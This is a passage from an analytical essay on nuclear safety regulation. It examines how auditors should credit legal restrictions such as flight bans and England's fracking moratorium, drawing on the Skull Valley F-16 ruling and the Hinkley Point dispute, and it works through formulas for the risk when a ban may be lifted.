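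The deciding factor in the case was how pilots behave in an emergency, not a ban, and no agreement kept the F-16s away from the site. The ruling is relevant because it shows what an auditor may demand when an applicant wants credit for the conduct of people neither of them controls.

The applicant could leave F-16 crashes out of its design if their probability was below one in a million a year. (For reactors, where an accident would do more harm, the figure is one in ten million.) Everyone started from the NRC's standard formula:

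*P* = *C* × *N* × *A* / *w*

*C* is the number of crashes per mile flown and *N* is the number of flights a year, so *C* × *N* gives the crashes expected each year along one mile of the valley. Dividing by *w*, the width of the airway in miles, converts this to crashes per square mile. Multiplying by *A*, the area that the site presents to a crashing aircraft, gives the yearly probability of a hit.

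| Input | Applicant | NRC staff | State of Utah | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per mile (*C*) | 2.736 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.736 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.10 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.736 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Flights a year (*N*) | 5,870 | 3,520 | 7,040 | 7,040 |
| Target in square miles (*A*) | 0.1337 | 0.1337 | 0.1337 | 0.1337 |
| Airway width in miles (*w*) | 10 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Hits a year (*P*) | 2.15 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.29 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.29 × 10⁻⁶ |

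All four results are over the limit, and the board's is more than four times the limit. The board accepted the applicant's crash rate, which came from ten years of Air Force records. Utah had wanted the rate for the F-16's whole service life, including its accident-prone early years. It argued that crashes would rise again as the aircraft aged, but the board saw no sign of that in the data.

The board preferred Utah's figure for the number of flights, which was based on the most recent and busiest year, because a safety calculation should use cautious inputs. It admitted that the true number was hard to predict, since a war overseas could take aircraft away from Hill and the closure of other bases could bring more in. NRC staff had halved the figure, arguing that only one aircraft in each pair flew close enough to hit the site. The board rejected this because the staff had removed half the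 aircraft but kept the full width of the airway for the rest.

A restriction can also raise a risk estimate. F-16 pilots could not enter the restricted airspace west of the valley without permission, and they kept about a mile clear of its edge. They also stayed away from the mountains to the east. The board concluded that most of them flew in a band about six miles wide, so the traffic over the site was denser than one would expect from the map.

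The same military airspace lowered the estimate for light civilian aircraft. The NRC's *Accidents at Nearby Sites* (2001) put the chance of such an aircraft hitting the site at no more than 1 in 100 million a year, partly because civilians may not enter the restricted areas and have limited use of the airspace next to them. The staff also had reports from pilots who had hardly ever seen a light aircraft in the valley. The case did not depend on the restriction alone, because the staff had an analysis in which a light aircraft failed to penetrate the casks significantly.

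### The applicant's extra factor

To bring the F-16 figure under the limit, the applicant multiplied it by a fifth factor, *R*, for the chance that a pilot about to eject would fail to steer away from the casks:

*R* = 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145

The 0.90 was the share of crashes in which the pilot would still have control of the aircraft, and the 0.95 was the share of those in which the pilot would avoid the site. Applying *R* to the board's own figure would give 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which is within the limit, so the dispute was over whether the board accepted *R*.

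Utah argued that the standard formula did not allow a fifth factor. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board disagreed, because the formula appears in staff guidance and an applicant may use another method if it can justify it. The board also accepted the 90% figure, though only just. The applicant's three experts, all retired senior Air Force officers, had reviewed 121 accident reports and identified 61 crashes that could have happened in the conditions of Skull Valley. The pilot had kept control in 58 of them.

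The experts chose the 95% figure before they looked at any accident reports and without a statistical analysis, and they first offered only 15 reports to support it. None of the experts had ever ejected from an aircraft. They reasoned that training would be enough because the weather in the valley was usually clear and a pilot would normally have a minute or more before ejecting.

Utah produced evidence against each of these points. Cloud or the nose of the aircraft can hide the ground. Pilots use up time and height trying to restart the engine so that they won't have to eject. Training did not prevent Colonel Frank Bernard from staying with his failing F-16 until it was 170 feet above the ground, although the manual told pilots to eject no lower than 2,000 feet. He survived, and the Air Force made a training film about his mistake. It also sent out a safety message in 1996 because crews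 kept ejecting too late. The board went through the accident reports itself and quoted pilot errors from 40 of them. Most of these errors had nothing to do with avoiding things on the ground, but they made it hard to believe that pilots under extreme stress would almost never fail.

By the applicant's own figures, the site would meet the limit only if pilots avoided it about 85% of the time when they had control. A British study in the record suggested about 50%, which would have put the result at more than twice the limit, and the board thought even that study was too crude to rely on. Because the applicant had the burden of proof, its failure to show that pilots would nearly always miss the casks was enough for the board to decide against it.

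The board noted that safety analysts normally allow for human error, whereas this applicant wanted credit for the expectation that people would not make errors. The judges knew of no nuclear licence that depended on reliable human behaviour without any engineered protection. The same concern applies to a drilling ban if the plant would be unsafe without it, although a ban has some advantages over a pilot's reflexes because its text is public and officials can check whether drillers obey it.

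NRC staff also argued that "one in a million" was only a rough guide and that five in a million should pass. The board replied that the formula was a screening tool for finding problems that deserved a closer look, and that stretching the limit would amount to ignoring such a problem.

### Two ways forward

The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board left the applicant two options. The applicant could persuade the Air Force to fly fewer aircraft down the valley or change their route, which would have been a restriction like the one DOE later proposed at Yucca Mountain. According to NRC guidance, military authorities had often agreed to such changes, but a statement filed for the Secretary of the Air Force made agreement look unlikely. The other option was to show that the casks, as designed or after strengthening, could survive an F-16 crash without serious harm to the public.

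The board also explained why it would not approve the site first and correct the estimate later. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down if a hazard turns out to be worse than expected. The board asked what the staff could order quickly at a storage site with 4,000 casks, and got no satisfactory answer. Casks would arrive slowly, and nothing in the record suggested that anyone could remove them much faster. As at Yucca Mountain, halting deliveries would leave the fuel already there in place, so an auditor has good reason to ask for more proof at the start.

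The applicant chose to argue about the casks. After another hearing, the board decided in February 2005, by two votes to one, that the yearly chance of a crash breaking open a cask and releasing radiation was below one in a million. The NRC issued the licence in 2006. Later that year the US Department of the Interior refused to approve the lease of the tribal land and a right of way for transporting the fuel. A federal court set aside both refusals in 2010, but the companies never built the site.

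### Whether a fixed limit is arbitrary

A cut-off at 100 years looks arbitrary, since guards don't suddenly stop being useful then, and it can make a site seem more dangerous than it is. While the government keeps its promise to own and watch the land, an assessment that assumes people will drill there overstates the risk, and the applicant may pay for unnecessary barriers as a result. Some commenters on the low-level waste rule complained that it gave too much weight to intruders, and the NRC responded by recalculating the concentration limits for buried waste.

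In its Federal Register reply, EPA concedes that no one can produce a "correct" estimate of future intrusion. An auditor who tried to settle case by case whether an agency would last 80 years or 300 would have little evidence and would face an applicant pressing for the larger number. A fixed limit avoids that argument. It also doesn't weaken protection, since the operator must maintain the controls whether or not they earn credit.

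EPA allowed partial credit for passive controls because it also accepted that too much pessimism could do harm. Salt isolates waste from flowing water particularly well, but it is easy to mine and often lies near other resources. If applicants had to assume that future societies would know nothing about a repository, they might have to reject salt in favour of rock that isolates the waste less well. EPA thought it fair to assume some memory of a deep repository, because reaching the waste takes a large, organised effort and the people behind it are likely to come across the records. It warned against applying this assumption to other kinds of site.

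These are reasonable answers for waste that stays dangerous for 10,000 years, where giving up a century or two of credit hardly weakens the applicant's case. For a plant with a working life of a few decades, a 100-year limit has no effect. An applicant could claim credit for a flight ban until the plant closed, although an air force can change its routes in a year. The limit guards against institutions fading away over generations, but a fully functioning legislature can still repeal a drilling ban.

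For restrictions of that kind, the auditor has to rely mainly on the demand for proof, which also has limits. An applicant can document that drillers obey the ban but has much less evidence that the legislature will keep it. The five-year recertification at WIPP suggests a more useful time limit. If credit for a ban lapsed every five years unless the applicant renewed its evidence, the auditor would not have to trust a forecast for the whole life of the plant, though both would still be unprepared for a repeal in the second year.

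## The view that a system must be safe even without the restriction

Under the strictest of the three positions, the applicant must show that its system would be safe even with the forbidden activity going on around it. The auditor gives the restriction no credit, so any protection it provides is extra. A repeal in the second year would then do no harm, because the plant could already withstand whatever the repeal allowed.

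An auditor who takes this position doesn't have to guess what a legislature will want in fifteen years, which is useful because nuclear inspectors are trained to judge concrete, steel and ground motion and have no special skill in forecasting elections. A building that can survive an earthquake caused by drilling will survive it whether the drilling was newly permitted, illegal or done by a method the law never mentioned. Nobody has to close a finished plant because a minister has changed energy policy, and Parliament can decide what to do about gas without affecting a reactor's safety case. The Skull Valley applicant eventually won largely in this way, by shifting its argument from what pilots would do to how strong its casks were.

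### Bounding cases and what they cost

Applicants usually use a bounding case, an analysis of the worst situation considered credible, to show that milder ones are also safe. They pick the most severe form the forbidden activity could take, calculate its effect on the plant, and show that the plant can withstand it.

A review by the engineering company Orano (2021) for ONR contains a worked example. ONR wanted to know how far from a nuclear site it should take an interest in new developments. Accidents at chemical works, fuel depots and major pipelines can all affect the surrounding area, but modelling every type of site would have taken a long time, so Orano looked for the type whose accidents could have effects farthest away. It chose the largest stores of liquefied natural gas, estimated that an accident at one could affect a nuclear site up to 12 kilometres away, and concluded that a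 12-kilometre zone was wide enough for all such facilities.

Analysing only a worst case saves a lot of work, but the result is only as good as the choice of worst case. Orano's listed assumptions include the largest amount of gas in a store, a pipeline pressure of 100 bar and a top speed of 120 metres a second for the tips of wind turbine blades. If somebody builds a bigger gas store, a distance of 12 kilometres may be too short. A bounding case therefore has conditions of its own, but inspectors can check some of them by measurement, such as the size of a tank.

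The cost of a bounding case depends on what else the plant must withstand. If another hazard already forces the designers to build strongly, allowing for the forbidden activity may cost almost nothing. British reactors have some of this strength against earthquakes. According to ONR's *Seismic Hazards* (2021), a guide for its inspectors, good practice is for a nuclear power plant to resist shaking that peaks at a tenth of the acceleration due to gravity, even if the calculated hazard at the site is lower. At Yucca Mountain, by contrast, DOE proposed the flight restrictions to avoid the expense of designing for a crash. For some hazards, no design may be affordable, and an auditor who insists on one is then in effect rejecting the site.

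### England's moratorium on fracking

Fracking near British nuclear sites is a good test of this view because the moratorium on fracking has already been lifted once and then reinstated. No published nuclear safety case appears to base its risk estimate on the moratorium, so the example tests the reasoning but doesn't show how an auditor ruled.

The government imposed the moratorium on fracking in November 2019, after tremors at Cuadrilla's Preston New Road site near Blackpool. As DrillOrDrop's *Fracking earthquakes are unpredictable and some will damage buildings* (2020) reported, ministers said it would stop "unless and until further evidence" showed companies could do it safely in England. Studies for the oil and gas regulator then found that nobody could predict the earthquakes.

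In 2022 ministers asked the British Geological Survey whether the science had advanced, so that they could consider their next steps, according to the UK government's *Review of the geological science of shale gas fracturing*. The resulting report, *Recent scientific advances in the understanding of induced seismicity from hydraulic fracturing* by Baptie, Segou and colleagues (2022), reached the government on 5 July. The government released it on 22 September and confirmed at the same time that it would lift the moratorium, although forecasting large induced earthquakes was still a scientific challenge, according to the British Geological Survey's *Scientific report published* (2022). An auditor who took the government at its word might have expected the ban to last until seismologists had solved the forecasting problem.

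The stated condition for lifting the moratorium had not been met, but gas had become very expensive. A scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the British Geological Survey's fracking review* thought the potential for shale gas in the UK was low, but that even a marginal gain in energy security should help with high prices. In October 2022 a new prime minister restored the moratorium. Ministers made all three changes by announcement, without a new Act of Parliament. The lifting and the restoration would both fit easily between two periodic reviews of a nuclear safety case. According to the geologist Stuart Haszeldine, the moratorium was still in force in March 2026.

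These events are strong evidence that auditors should not try to forecast politics. A careful forecaster in 2019 would have studied the seismology, because ministers had tied their decision to it, and would have wrongly predicted what happened in 2022. It is less clear that an applicant could avoid relying on the moratorium by showing that its plant would withstand fracking.

### The dispute over Hinkley Point

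ONR made roughly that argument about Hinkley Point in Somerset in October 2019, the month before the moratorium began. The French company EDF was building a new station there, Hinkley Point C, next to the ageing Hinkley Point B.

In 2016 South Western Energy received three licences to explore for oil and gas in the area. Kevin Ogilvie-White, who founded the campaign group Frack Free Exmoor, Quantocks and Sedgemoor, asked the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) whether anyone had reviewed the earthquake study for Hinkley Point since then, or planned to. ONR (2019) replied that it held no information about any review or plan. It also knew of no correspondence on the subject with the oil regulator, the station's operator, the county council or the exploration company. Ogilvie-White told DrillOrDrop that this was "a gaping hole" in the safety case. He also worried that planners would have only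 16 weeks to decide on a drilling application.

In a response that DrillOrDrop published in full, ONR said the design of Hinkley Point C already covers the hazard. Engineers design the station for shaking that, on a conservative estimate, the site will exceed only once in 10,000 years on average. They add further margins at later stages, so the station should survive considerably stronger shaking. Earthquakes from fracking are small and move the ground only slightly, so ONR did not consider them a risk to the station. It added that the operator has to review its safety case periodically anyway.

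This is a bounding case in outline, where a rare, strong natural earthquake represents every weaker one. ONR did not rely on any ban. If its argument is sound, the policy changes since 2019 have not affected the safety of Hinkley Point C.

Ogilvie-White replied that ONR had dealt with rare earthquakes, but he had asked about frequent ones. Fracking near Blackpool had caused more than 130 tremors in August 2019 alone, and he wanted to know what a long series of them would do, especially to Hinkley Point B.

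For Hinkley Point C, ONR has a better answer than the one it gave. Its seismic guidance says a new plant should have an "operating basis earthquake", a level of shaking that can happen repeatedly without impairing any structure or component. If fracking tremors stay below that level, their number does not matter. Seismic studies also leave out earthquakes below a minimum magnitude, which carry too little energy to affect the design of a well-engineered plant. ONR's *Analysis of Seismic Hazards for Nuclear Sites* (2018), written by its expert panel, puts the usual minimum between 4 and 5, and ONR will not accept anything above 5. The largest tremor at Preston New Road had a magnitude of 2.9. An increase of one in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so a magnitude 4 earthquake releases roughly 45 times as much as that tremor did.

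The objection is stronger for Hinkley Point B. Its reactor cores were stacks of graphite bricks, and in 2018 EDF had reported cracks in some of them. EDF said that the cracks would matter only in a major earthquake. But ONR had disclosed, in answer to another request, that cracked bricks might let the core move more in an earthquake, and Ogilvie-White feared that this could interfere with the control rods that shut the reactor down. In its 2018 paper, the panel warns that the choice of minimum magnitude needs particular justification at older plants, where components may be more sensitive to shaking.

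ONR's *Notes of Progress Meeting 11* (2019), a record of its expert panel's meeting that November, says that a reviewer of the earthquake analysis for the graphite at Hinkley Point B and a sister station raised concerns about the quality of the safety case documents and needed some important technical points clarified. None of this shows that a magnitude 2.9 tremor could have harmed Hinkley Point B. However, ONR's published answer covered only Hinkley Point C, so the campaigners had no bounding case to examine for the older station. EDF shut Hinkley Point B in August 2022, the month before the government lifted the moratorium.

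### How large a fracking earthquake could be

ONR's argument about Hinkley Point C depends on fracking earthquakes staying small. The figure of 1 in 10,000 cannot guarantee that, because it describes natural earthquakes. Analysts usually remove events with a human cause, such as quarry blasts, from the historical record before they calculate the hazard. The standard method also assumes that earthquakes occur at a steady long-term rate. ONR's panel wrote that induced seismicity "can never be treated as a stationary process". The number of fracking earthquakes, for example, depends on how many wells companies frack.

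If fracking could cause earthquakes stronger than the design basis, their frequency would have to be added to that of natural ones. In the invented drilling example, ten wells a year would produce one damaging earthquake in 5,000 years. Taking "damaging" to mean stronger than the design basis, the total frequency becomes

1/10,000 + 1/5,000 = 3/10,000 a year,

or three times the frequency that the designers were aiming for. ONR's argument works only if the second term is close to zero, and for that there has to be some upper limit on the earthquakes that fracking can cause near the site.

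In November 2019, the month after ONR replied to the campaigners, its panel discussed a draft research paper on fracking and nuclear sites. According to the meeting notes, the answer to a question about the largest possible event was that nobody could say without more extensive work. The panel wanted the paper to cover the likelihood of a large rupture spreading down into deeper rock and of undetected large ruptures near the surface. It also wanted a warning that a small sample of past tremors is a poor guide to future ones.

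The panel agreed to continue the paper despite the moratorium the government had announced earlier that month. On the strictest view that was the right decision, because a ban is no reason to stop studying the hazard. The panel planned to complete a full draft in summer 2020, but ONR does not appear to have published a finished version.

Injecting fluid underground has caused much larger earthquakes in other countries. *Hydraulic Fracturing and Seismicity Risks in the UK* (Haszeldine, 2026) gives examples including a magnitude 3.4 earthquake at Basel, Switzerland, in 2006 and a magnitude 5.4 earthquake at Pohang, South Korea, in 2017, two months after the last injection there. Both were at geothermal projects, which usually involve deeper and harder rock than Lancashire's shale, so they do not show that fracking in Somerset could cause earthquakes that large. But an earthquake the size of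 Pohang's is too large for any British nuclear operator to leave out of its seismic study.

An applicant who limits the earthquake size by assuming that drillers follow the rules is still relying on restrictions, and an auditor who gives no credit for the moratorium should give none for these rules either. British companies, for example, may not frack rock less than a kilometre down, and under a "traffic light" system they must pause when a tremor is too strong. There is also some practical reason for caution about the traffic lights. The panel noted that a red light had led to closure in Alberta but only to an 18-hour suspension in Britain, and Haszeldine points out that the precautions at Preston New Road did not prevent the magnitude 2.9 earthquake. Without any of these rules, the applicant would have to set the upper limit from geology alone, which the panel said nobody had done.

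Even a thorough study might not free the applicant from relying on a restriction. The 2018 panel paper suggests calculating the shaking from induced earthquakes and comparing it with the design basis. If the shaking exceeded the design basis, one response could be to suspend, move or otherwise change the activity that causes the earthquakes. For a reactor already running, that could well be cheaper than strengthening the plant, but it would be a new restriction that could also be lifted.

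### Distance as a substitute for a bounding case

Even if nobody can say how large a fracking earthquake might be, an auditor could ask for the wells to be far enough from a nuclear site. ONR cannot require this because planning authorities decide on applications, but it can set the distance within which it wants to be told about them. In 2020 it proposed a distance of at least 3 kilometres around every nuclear site, and 30 kilometres for types of development whose effects could reach further, including fracking.

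Based on its calculation for gas stores, Orano thought ONR could reduce the larger distance to 12 kilometres, but only if ONR took fracking out of the group. A gas store can release no more gas than it holds. Orano had no comparable limit for fracking and could not rule out effects from induced earthquakes beyond 12 kilometres. It therefore proposed a category of special cases that ONR would ask to be told about at any distance. The category would also cover airports, rocket launch sites, reservoirs, military training airspace and firing ranges.

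With no distance limit, ONR could receive a great many applications, although Orano expected few because such developments are unusual. The main alternative was to rely on the national planning process for major infrastructure. That process covers large airports and reservoirs, but fracking does not count as major infrastructure in its own right, so ONR might never hear about a well.

Orano also advised ONR to keep watching the moratorium "in case the government's position changes", and the position did change eighteen months later. It warned that companies use, or may use in future, similar techniques for geothermal power and carbon dioxide storage, neither of which the shale gas moratorium covers.

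These zones provide only warning, which is much less than a bounding case provides. ONR can advise against a well only if it has some idea of how the well could affect the plant. Orano told operators not to treat the distances as limits on their own monitoring.

### Fracking outside the moratorium

The moratorium has only ever applied to what the Petroleum Act 1998 calls "associated hydraulic fracturing", which means fracking shale with more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid at each stage or more than 10,000 in total. A company that uses less fluid, or fracks a different rock, may apply for permission in the ordinary way. Europa Oil and Gas has done so at Burniston in North Yorkshire, where it wants to inject between 1,200 and 2,000 cubic metres, in four treatments, into a well that mainly targets sandstone.

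Friends of the Earth, which opposes the project, asked Haszeldine for a statement on the earthquake risk and published it in March 2026. Haszeldine argues that the volume of fluid injected is a poor predictor of the hazard. In the Preston New Road well that caused the largest tremor, Cuadrilla planned to inject no more than 765 cubic metres at any stage. It had injected 2,485 cubic metres in seven stages, an average of 355 per stage, when it stopped three days before the earthquake. The treatments at Burniston would average 300 to 500 cubic metres. He concludes that small volumes can trigger earthquakes where the rock is already close to breaking, and that nobody can rule this out at Burniston.

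Two of the comparisons with Preston New Road are weaker than they look. Haszeldine writes that regulators would class Cuadrilla's work there as low-volume fracking, but the Act also counts the total volume, and fourteen stages of 765 cubic metres would exceed 10,000. Before the earthquake, Cuadrilla may well have planned to inject that much. Friends of the Earth's *Hydraulic fracturing and seismicity risks in the UK* emphasises that Burniston would use more fluid than Cuadrilla did in the week before the earthquake. But over all seven stages, Cuadrilla used more than the maximum proposed for Burniston. Neither point does much to justify the legal threshold as a safety limit, because the rock at Preston New Road slipped after 2,485 cubic metres, whatever the company planned to inject later.

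The government has taken a different position. In December 2025, three months before Haszeldine's statement, the energy minister Michael Shanks told Parliament that "the evidence base is not there at the moment" to suggest that low-volume fracking carries the same risks as fracking for shale gas. Evidence from a shale well in Lancashire cannot settle what would happen in Yorkshire sandstone, and the disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. Shanks wanted evidence that the risks are the same before extending the ban, while Haszeldine thinks developers should have to show that small volumes will not cause earthquakes.

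An applicant that called the risk from fracking negligible because of the moratorium would have overlooked wells like the one at Burniston, and could be wrong even while the moratorium was fully in force. An applicant with a bounding case would have to show that its plant could withstand the strongest earthquake that any well within range might cause, however the Petroleum Act classifies the well. For fracking in Britain, nobody has yet published a figure for that earthquake that an auditor could check.

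## Whether the chance of lifting belongs in the risk estimate

If geologists did publish such a figure, an applicant could calculate its plant's risk both with and without a drilling ban, but the three positions would still lead to different numbers in the safety case. An auditor who ties the approval to the ban would accept the risk with the ban in force. One who gives the ban no credit would want the risk without it. One who gives it limited credit would need a figure between the two, which depends on how likely the ban is to end.

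The calculation needs five quantities:

- *r*₀, the yearly risk with the restriction in force;
- *r*₁, the yearly risk without it;
- *L*, the yearly chance that somebody lifts it;
- *T*, the number of years the approval lasts;
- *d*, the delay, in years, between lifting and the moment when the applicant halts the operation or puts new protection in place.

Suppose a plant has *r*₀ = 1 in 10 million, *r*₁ = 1 in 10,000, *L* = 5% and *T* = ten years. Both *r*₀ and *r*₁ are the yearly chance that an accident at the plant kills a particular neighbour.

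### If the plant keeps running after lifting

If *L* stays the same from year to year, the chance that the ban is still in force after *t* years is e^(−*L*·*t*), where e is about 2.718. After ten years that is 61%. Adding up this chance over the whole approval gives the expected number of years with the ban, (1 − e^(−*L*·*T*))/*L*, which is about 7.87. The other 2.13 years are years without it. The neighbour bears *r*₀ throughout and the extra risk, *r*₁ − *r*₀, in the years without the ban, so the expected risk over the approval is

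*r*₀·*T* + (*r*₁ − *r*₀)·(*T* − (1 − e^(−*L*·*T*))/*L*).

For the invented plant this comes to about 2.1 in 10,000 over ten years, or 2.1 in 100,000 a year. That is about 214 times the figure an applicant would state if it assumed the ban would last. A 5% chance makes so much difference because one year without the ban carries as much risk as a thousand years with it.

The choice of figure would decide how closely British inspectors looked at the plant. Under its draft principles, ONR treats a yearly risk of death from accidents above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable. Below 1 in a million, it tells inspectors not to seek further improvements, as long as the estimate is credible. The plant is well below the lower threshold if the safety case uses *r*₀, between the two if it uses the ten-year average, and exactly at the upper one if it uses *r*₁.

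A serious drawback of the average, 2.1 in 100,000, is that the neighbour never faces that risk. The risk is 1 in 10 million while the ban lasts and 1 in 10,000 afterwards. ONR's draft warns that an operator that wants to justify a period of heightened risk should not rely solely on numerical estimates, or on spreading the risk over a longer period. ONR's examples are difficult repairs, ageing plants and decommissioning, but the warning seems to apply equally to the years after a repeal.

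The formula also assumes that lifting is permanent and unrelated to the size of *r*₁. England reinstated its fracking moratorium within weeks of lifting it, and in a case like that the formula would overstate the risk. But a government is most likely to end a drilling ban when gas is expensive, which is also when companies want to drill the most wells. If thirty wells a year followed a repeal instead of ten, *r*₁ would be about 3 in 10,000.

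### If the plant stops

An approval bound to the ban does not let the applicant carry on for years after a repeal. The extra risk then lasts only for the delay *d*. In each year that the ban is in force, there is a chance *L* that it ends, followed by *d* years at the higher risk, so the added risk for each year in force is about

*L*·*d*·(*r*₁ − *r*₀).

With a delay of three months, the invented plant's yearly risk rises from 0.1 in a million to about 1.35 in a million, slightly above ONR's lower line. The added risk is only about 14% of *r*₀ with a delay of one day, and it equals *r*₀ with a delay of about a week. The table shows how the results change with *L*.

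| Yearly chance of lifting (*L*) | Plant keeps running (ten-year average) | Plant stops after three months | Plant stops after one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9 in a million | 0.35 in a million | 0.10 in a million |
| 5% | 21 in a million | 1.35 in a million | 0.11 in a million |
| 20% | 57 in a million | 5.1 in a million | 0.15 in a million |

Tying the approval to the restriction can therefore justify stating a figure close to *r*₀, but only if the applicant can stop quickly. Nobody could have moved the waste quickly at Yucca Mountain or Skull Valley, so *d* might have been years.

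American reactor operators do much the same sum when they ask for more time to repair safety equipment while the reactor is running. In Revision 1 of NRC's *RG 1.177*, the guide to such requests, operators multiply how often the equipment is out of service by how long each outage lasts, which corresponds to *L*·*d*. They also calculate the risk of a single outage, by taking the rise in the yearly frequency of core damage and multiplying it by the duration. The NRC regarded an increase of less than 1 in a million per outage as small. (It released NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.177, Revision 2* (2021) ten years later.)

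The measure for a single outage corresponds to (*r*₁ − *r*₀)·*d*, which does not contain *L*, so an auditor could apply it to a ban without making political predictions. If the invented plant's figures were frequencies of core damage, the guideline would allow it to run for less than four days after a repeal. For a one-off extension, the guide allowed ten times as much risk if the operator took effective steps to reduce the danger in the meantime, which would give the plant about five weeks. However, the measure treats a ban that is likely to end next year the same as one that has lasted fifty years. It limits the damage from one repeal but not the number of repeals.

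### If some of the activity goes on anyway

Breaches and gaps in the law let some drilling continue while the ban is in force. If a fraction *f* of the forbidden activity goes on regardless, and the harm is proportional to the amount of activity, the yearly risk is

*r*₀ + *f*·(*r*₁ − *r*₀).

If the leakage *f* is 1%, the invented plant's risk is 1.1 in a million, or 11 times *r*₀. That is almost as high as the risk with a three-month delay, when *L*·*d* is 1.25% and enters the sum in the same way as *f*. But leakage raises the risk from the first day of the approval, and a plan to stop when Parliament repeals the ban would not reduce that risk. In the earlier drilling example, there are two geothermal wells a year against ten wells that the ban prevents, which would make *f* 20% and the risk about 200 times *r*₀.

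The formula may understate the risk from illegal drilling. A company that ignores a drilling ban probably won't follow the rules on injection pressure either, so its wells could be more dangerous than lawful ones. If so, the auditor should give each illegal well more weight than a lawful one.

### Whether a repeal can have a probability

Two of the formulas need a value for *L*, and it is debatable whether anybody could estimate one for a political or commercial decision. Reactor operators can estimate the equivalent value for repairs more easily, because pumps and generators fail often enough to provide frequencies from the operators' own records or from the rest of the industry.

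There is usually much less data on a ban. The government lifted England's fracking moratorium once in the roughly six years from November 2019 to March 2026, which suggests an *L* of about 16% a year. But with only one event, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 88%. If the invented plant kept running, those limits would give average risks of 2 in a million and 89 in a million a year. Even this range assumes that the politics of those six years were typical.

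British regulators do not use probabilities for deliberate attacks. ONR excludes security from a description of its risk-informed framework because an "intelligent adversary" acts deliberately, which does not lend itself to numerical estimates as many safety problems do. A legislature also acts deliberately, but it differs from a saboteur, who studies the defences and attacks the weakest one, so that any estimate may change what he does. Parliament would end a drilling ban over gas prices or jobs, quite possibly without thinking about the plant, and outsiders can follow those pressures in the news.

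The best argument for estimating *L* is that an auditor cannot really avoid it. Stating only *r*₀ amounts to setting *L* to zero, and stating only *r*₁ amounts to assuming that the ban has already gone. Similarly, the 100-year limit on credit for guards at waste sites amounts to assuming that the guards are certain to stay for a century and certain to leave the next day. Regulators also accept other forecasts about society. ONR's draft principles, for example, call for estimates of off-site risk to consider reasonable expectations about changes in the local population. Even when the EPA refused credit for the markers at WIPP, it did not rule out assigning a probability to human behaviour centuries ahead.

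If anyone estimates *L*, it should probably not be the applicant alone. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for British nuclear operators, describes an author who learned that a building had had two fires in the past ten years. The author argued that fires would not happen again because staff had taken steps to prevent them, and put the frequency at 1 in 10,000 a year. An applicant could easily make the same argument about a ban that a government had lifted once and then restored.

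A very cautious value can also distort the estimate. The added risk during a delay is the product of *L*, *d* and *r*₁ − *r*₀, so if an applicant sets each of them ten times too high, the result is a thousand times too high. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum gives an example of this compounding in estimates of radiation dose. It cites advice to use averages for nearly all the inputs and cautious values for one or two, which should give a result near the 95th percentile. For a ban, that might mean a cautious *L* and best estimates for the other two, although the advice was not written with politics in mind.

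### Decisions that do not need an exact figure

Decision analysts speak of "deep uncertainty" when people do not know the probabilities, or cannot agree on them or on the model that should produce them. A common approach is to test whether a decision changes over the whole range of plausible values. In the table above, the plant that stops within a day is below ONR's lower line for every value of *L*, and the plant that keeps running is always above it. Only the plant that needs three months crosses the line as *L* changes, so whether *L* is 1% or 5% is worth arguing about only for that plant.

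An auditor can also work backwards from the limit. Suppose that waste stayed on the surface at Yucca Mountain for all fifty years and that operations continued after the flight restrictions were lifted. With crash frequencies of 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ a year under the restrictions and roughly 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ without them, the total in the first formula reaches the limit of 1 in 10,000 when *L*, the yearly chance of lifting, is about 0.24%, or 1 in 400. DOE would have needed to show that the chance would stay below that for half a century. The auditor can judge whether anyone could be confident of this without forecasting Air Force policy.

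Scenario analysis describes a few possible futures in some detail without assigning them probabilities. For a drilling ban, these might be that the ban stays, that Parliament repeals it in a quiet year and a few companies return, or that Parliament repeals it during a gas crisis and the companies all return at once. The applicant calculates the risk in each. This handles the link between *L* and *r*₁ well, because the analyst can put the high gas price, the repeal and the rush of drilling in the same scenario. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the scenarios, and any that nobody thought of, such as geothermal drilling, are left out. A reader who sees three scenarios side by side may also treat them as equally likely.

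### Reporting both figures

The simplest alternative to estimating *L* is to report *r*₀ and *r*₁ side by side. American rules already require something like this when the owner of a contaminated site wants to end its nuclear licence but leave some radioactivity behind, with legal controls on how people may use the land. Under *§ 20.1403 Criteria for license termination under restricted conditions*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the average member of the most exposed group may receive no more than 25 millirem a year from the site with the controls in force, and no more than 100 if the controls were no longer in effect.

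The owner does not have to say how likely the controls are to fail, because the second limit allows the dose to rise at most fourfold if they do. In the invented plant, the risk rises a thousandfold. A regulator that borrowed the idea would set a maximum for *r*₁ as well as for *r*₀, and many applicants who depend on a ban would fail it. This approach falls between the strictest view and the other two, since the site may be less safe without the controls but must not become very dangerous.

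The regulator still judges how long the controls will last, but it expresses that judgement as conditions rather than as a percentage. The rule allows a dose of up to 500 millirem if the controls fail, provided the owner shows that further clean-up is not technically achievable, would be prohibitively expensive or would do more harm than good. The owner must also provide "durable" controls and enough money for a government body or an independent third party to check them at least every five years. The eCFR text also requires every owner who uses this option to ask local people whether the controls will be enforceable.

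If the safety case gives only *r*₀, readers may not realise that a ban is involved. With only *r*₁, they cannot tell that the ban is preventing nearly all of the risk, and may give the hazard too much attention. According to the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum, mixing cautious figures with best estimates can skew the picture of where the highest risks are. If the safety case lists drilling at *r*₁ and every other hazard at its present level, drilling may look like the plant's worst problem, and the operator may neglect a pump that could fail while the ban is still in force.

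*r*₁ is also hard to estimate, because nobody can observe the plant without the ban until the ban ends. (AI developers have an easier task, because they can switch off a model's safeguards and test it.) The Forum describes an operator whose worst-case doses were about 200 times its best estimates. When the operator reviewed the best estimates, it found they were already cautious enough. An *r*₁ built from worst cases could be wrong by a similar factor, so both figures should be best estimates if an auditor compares them.

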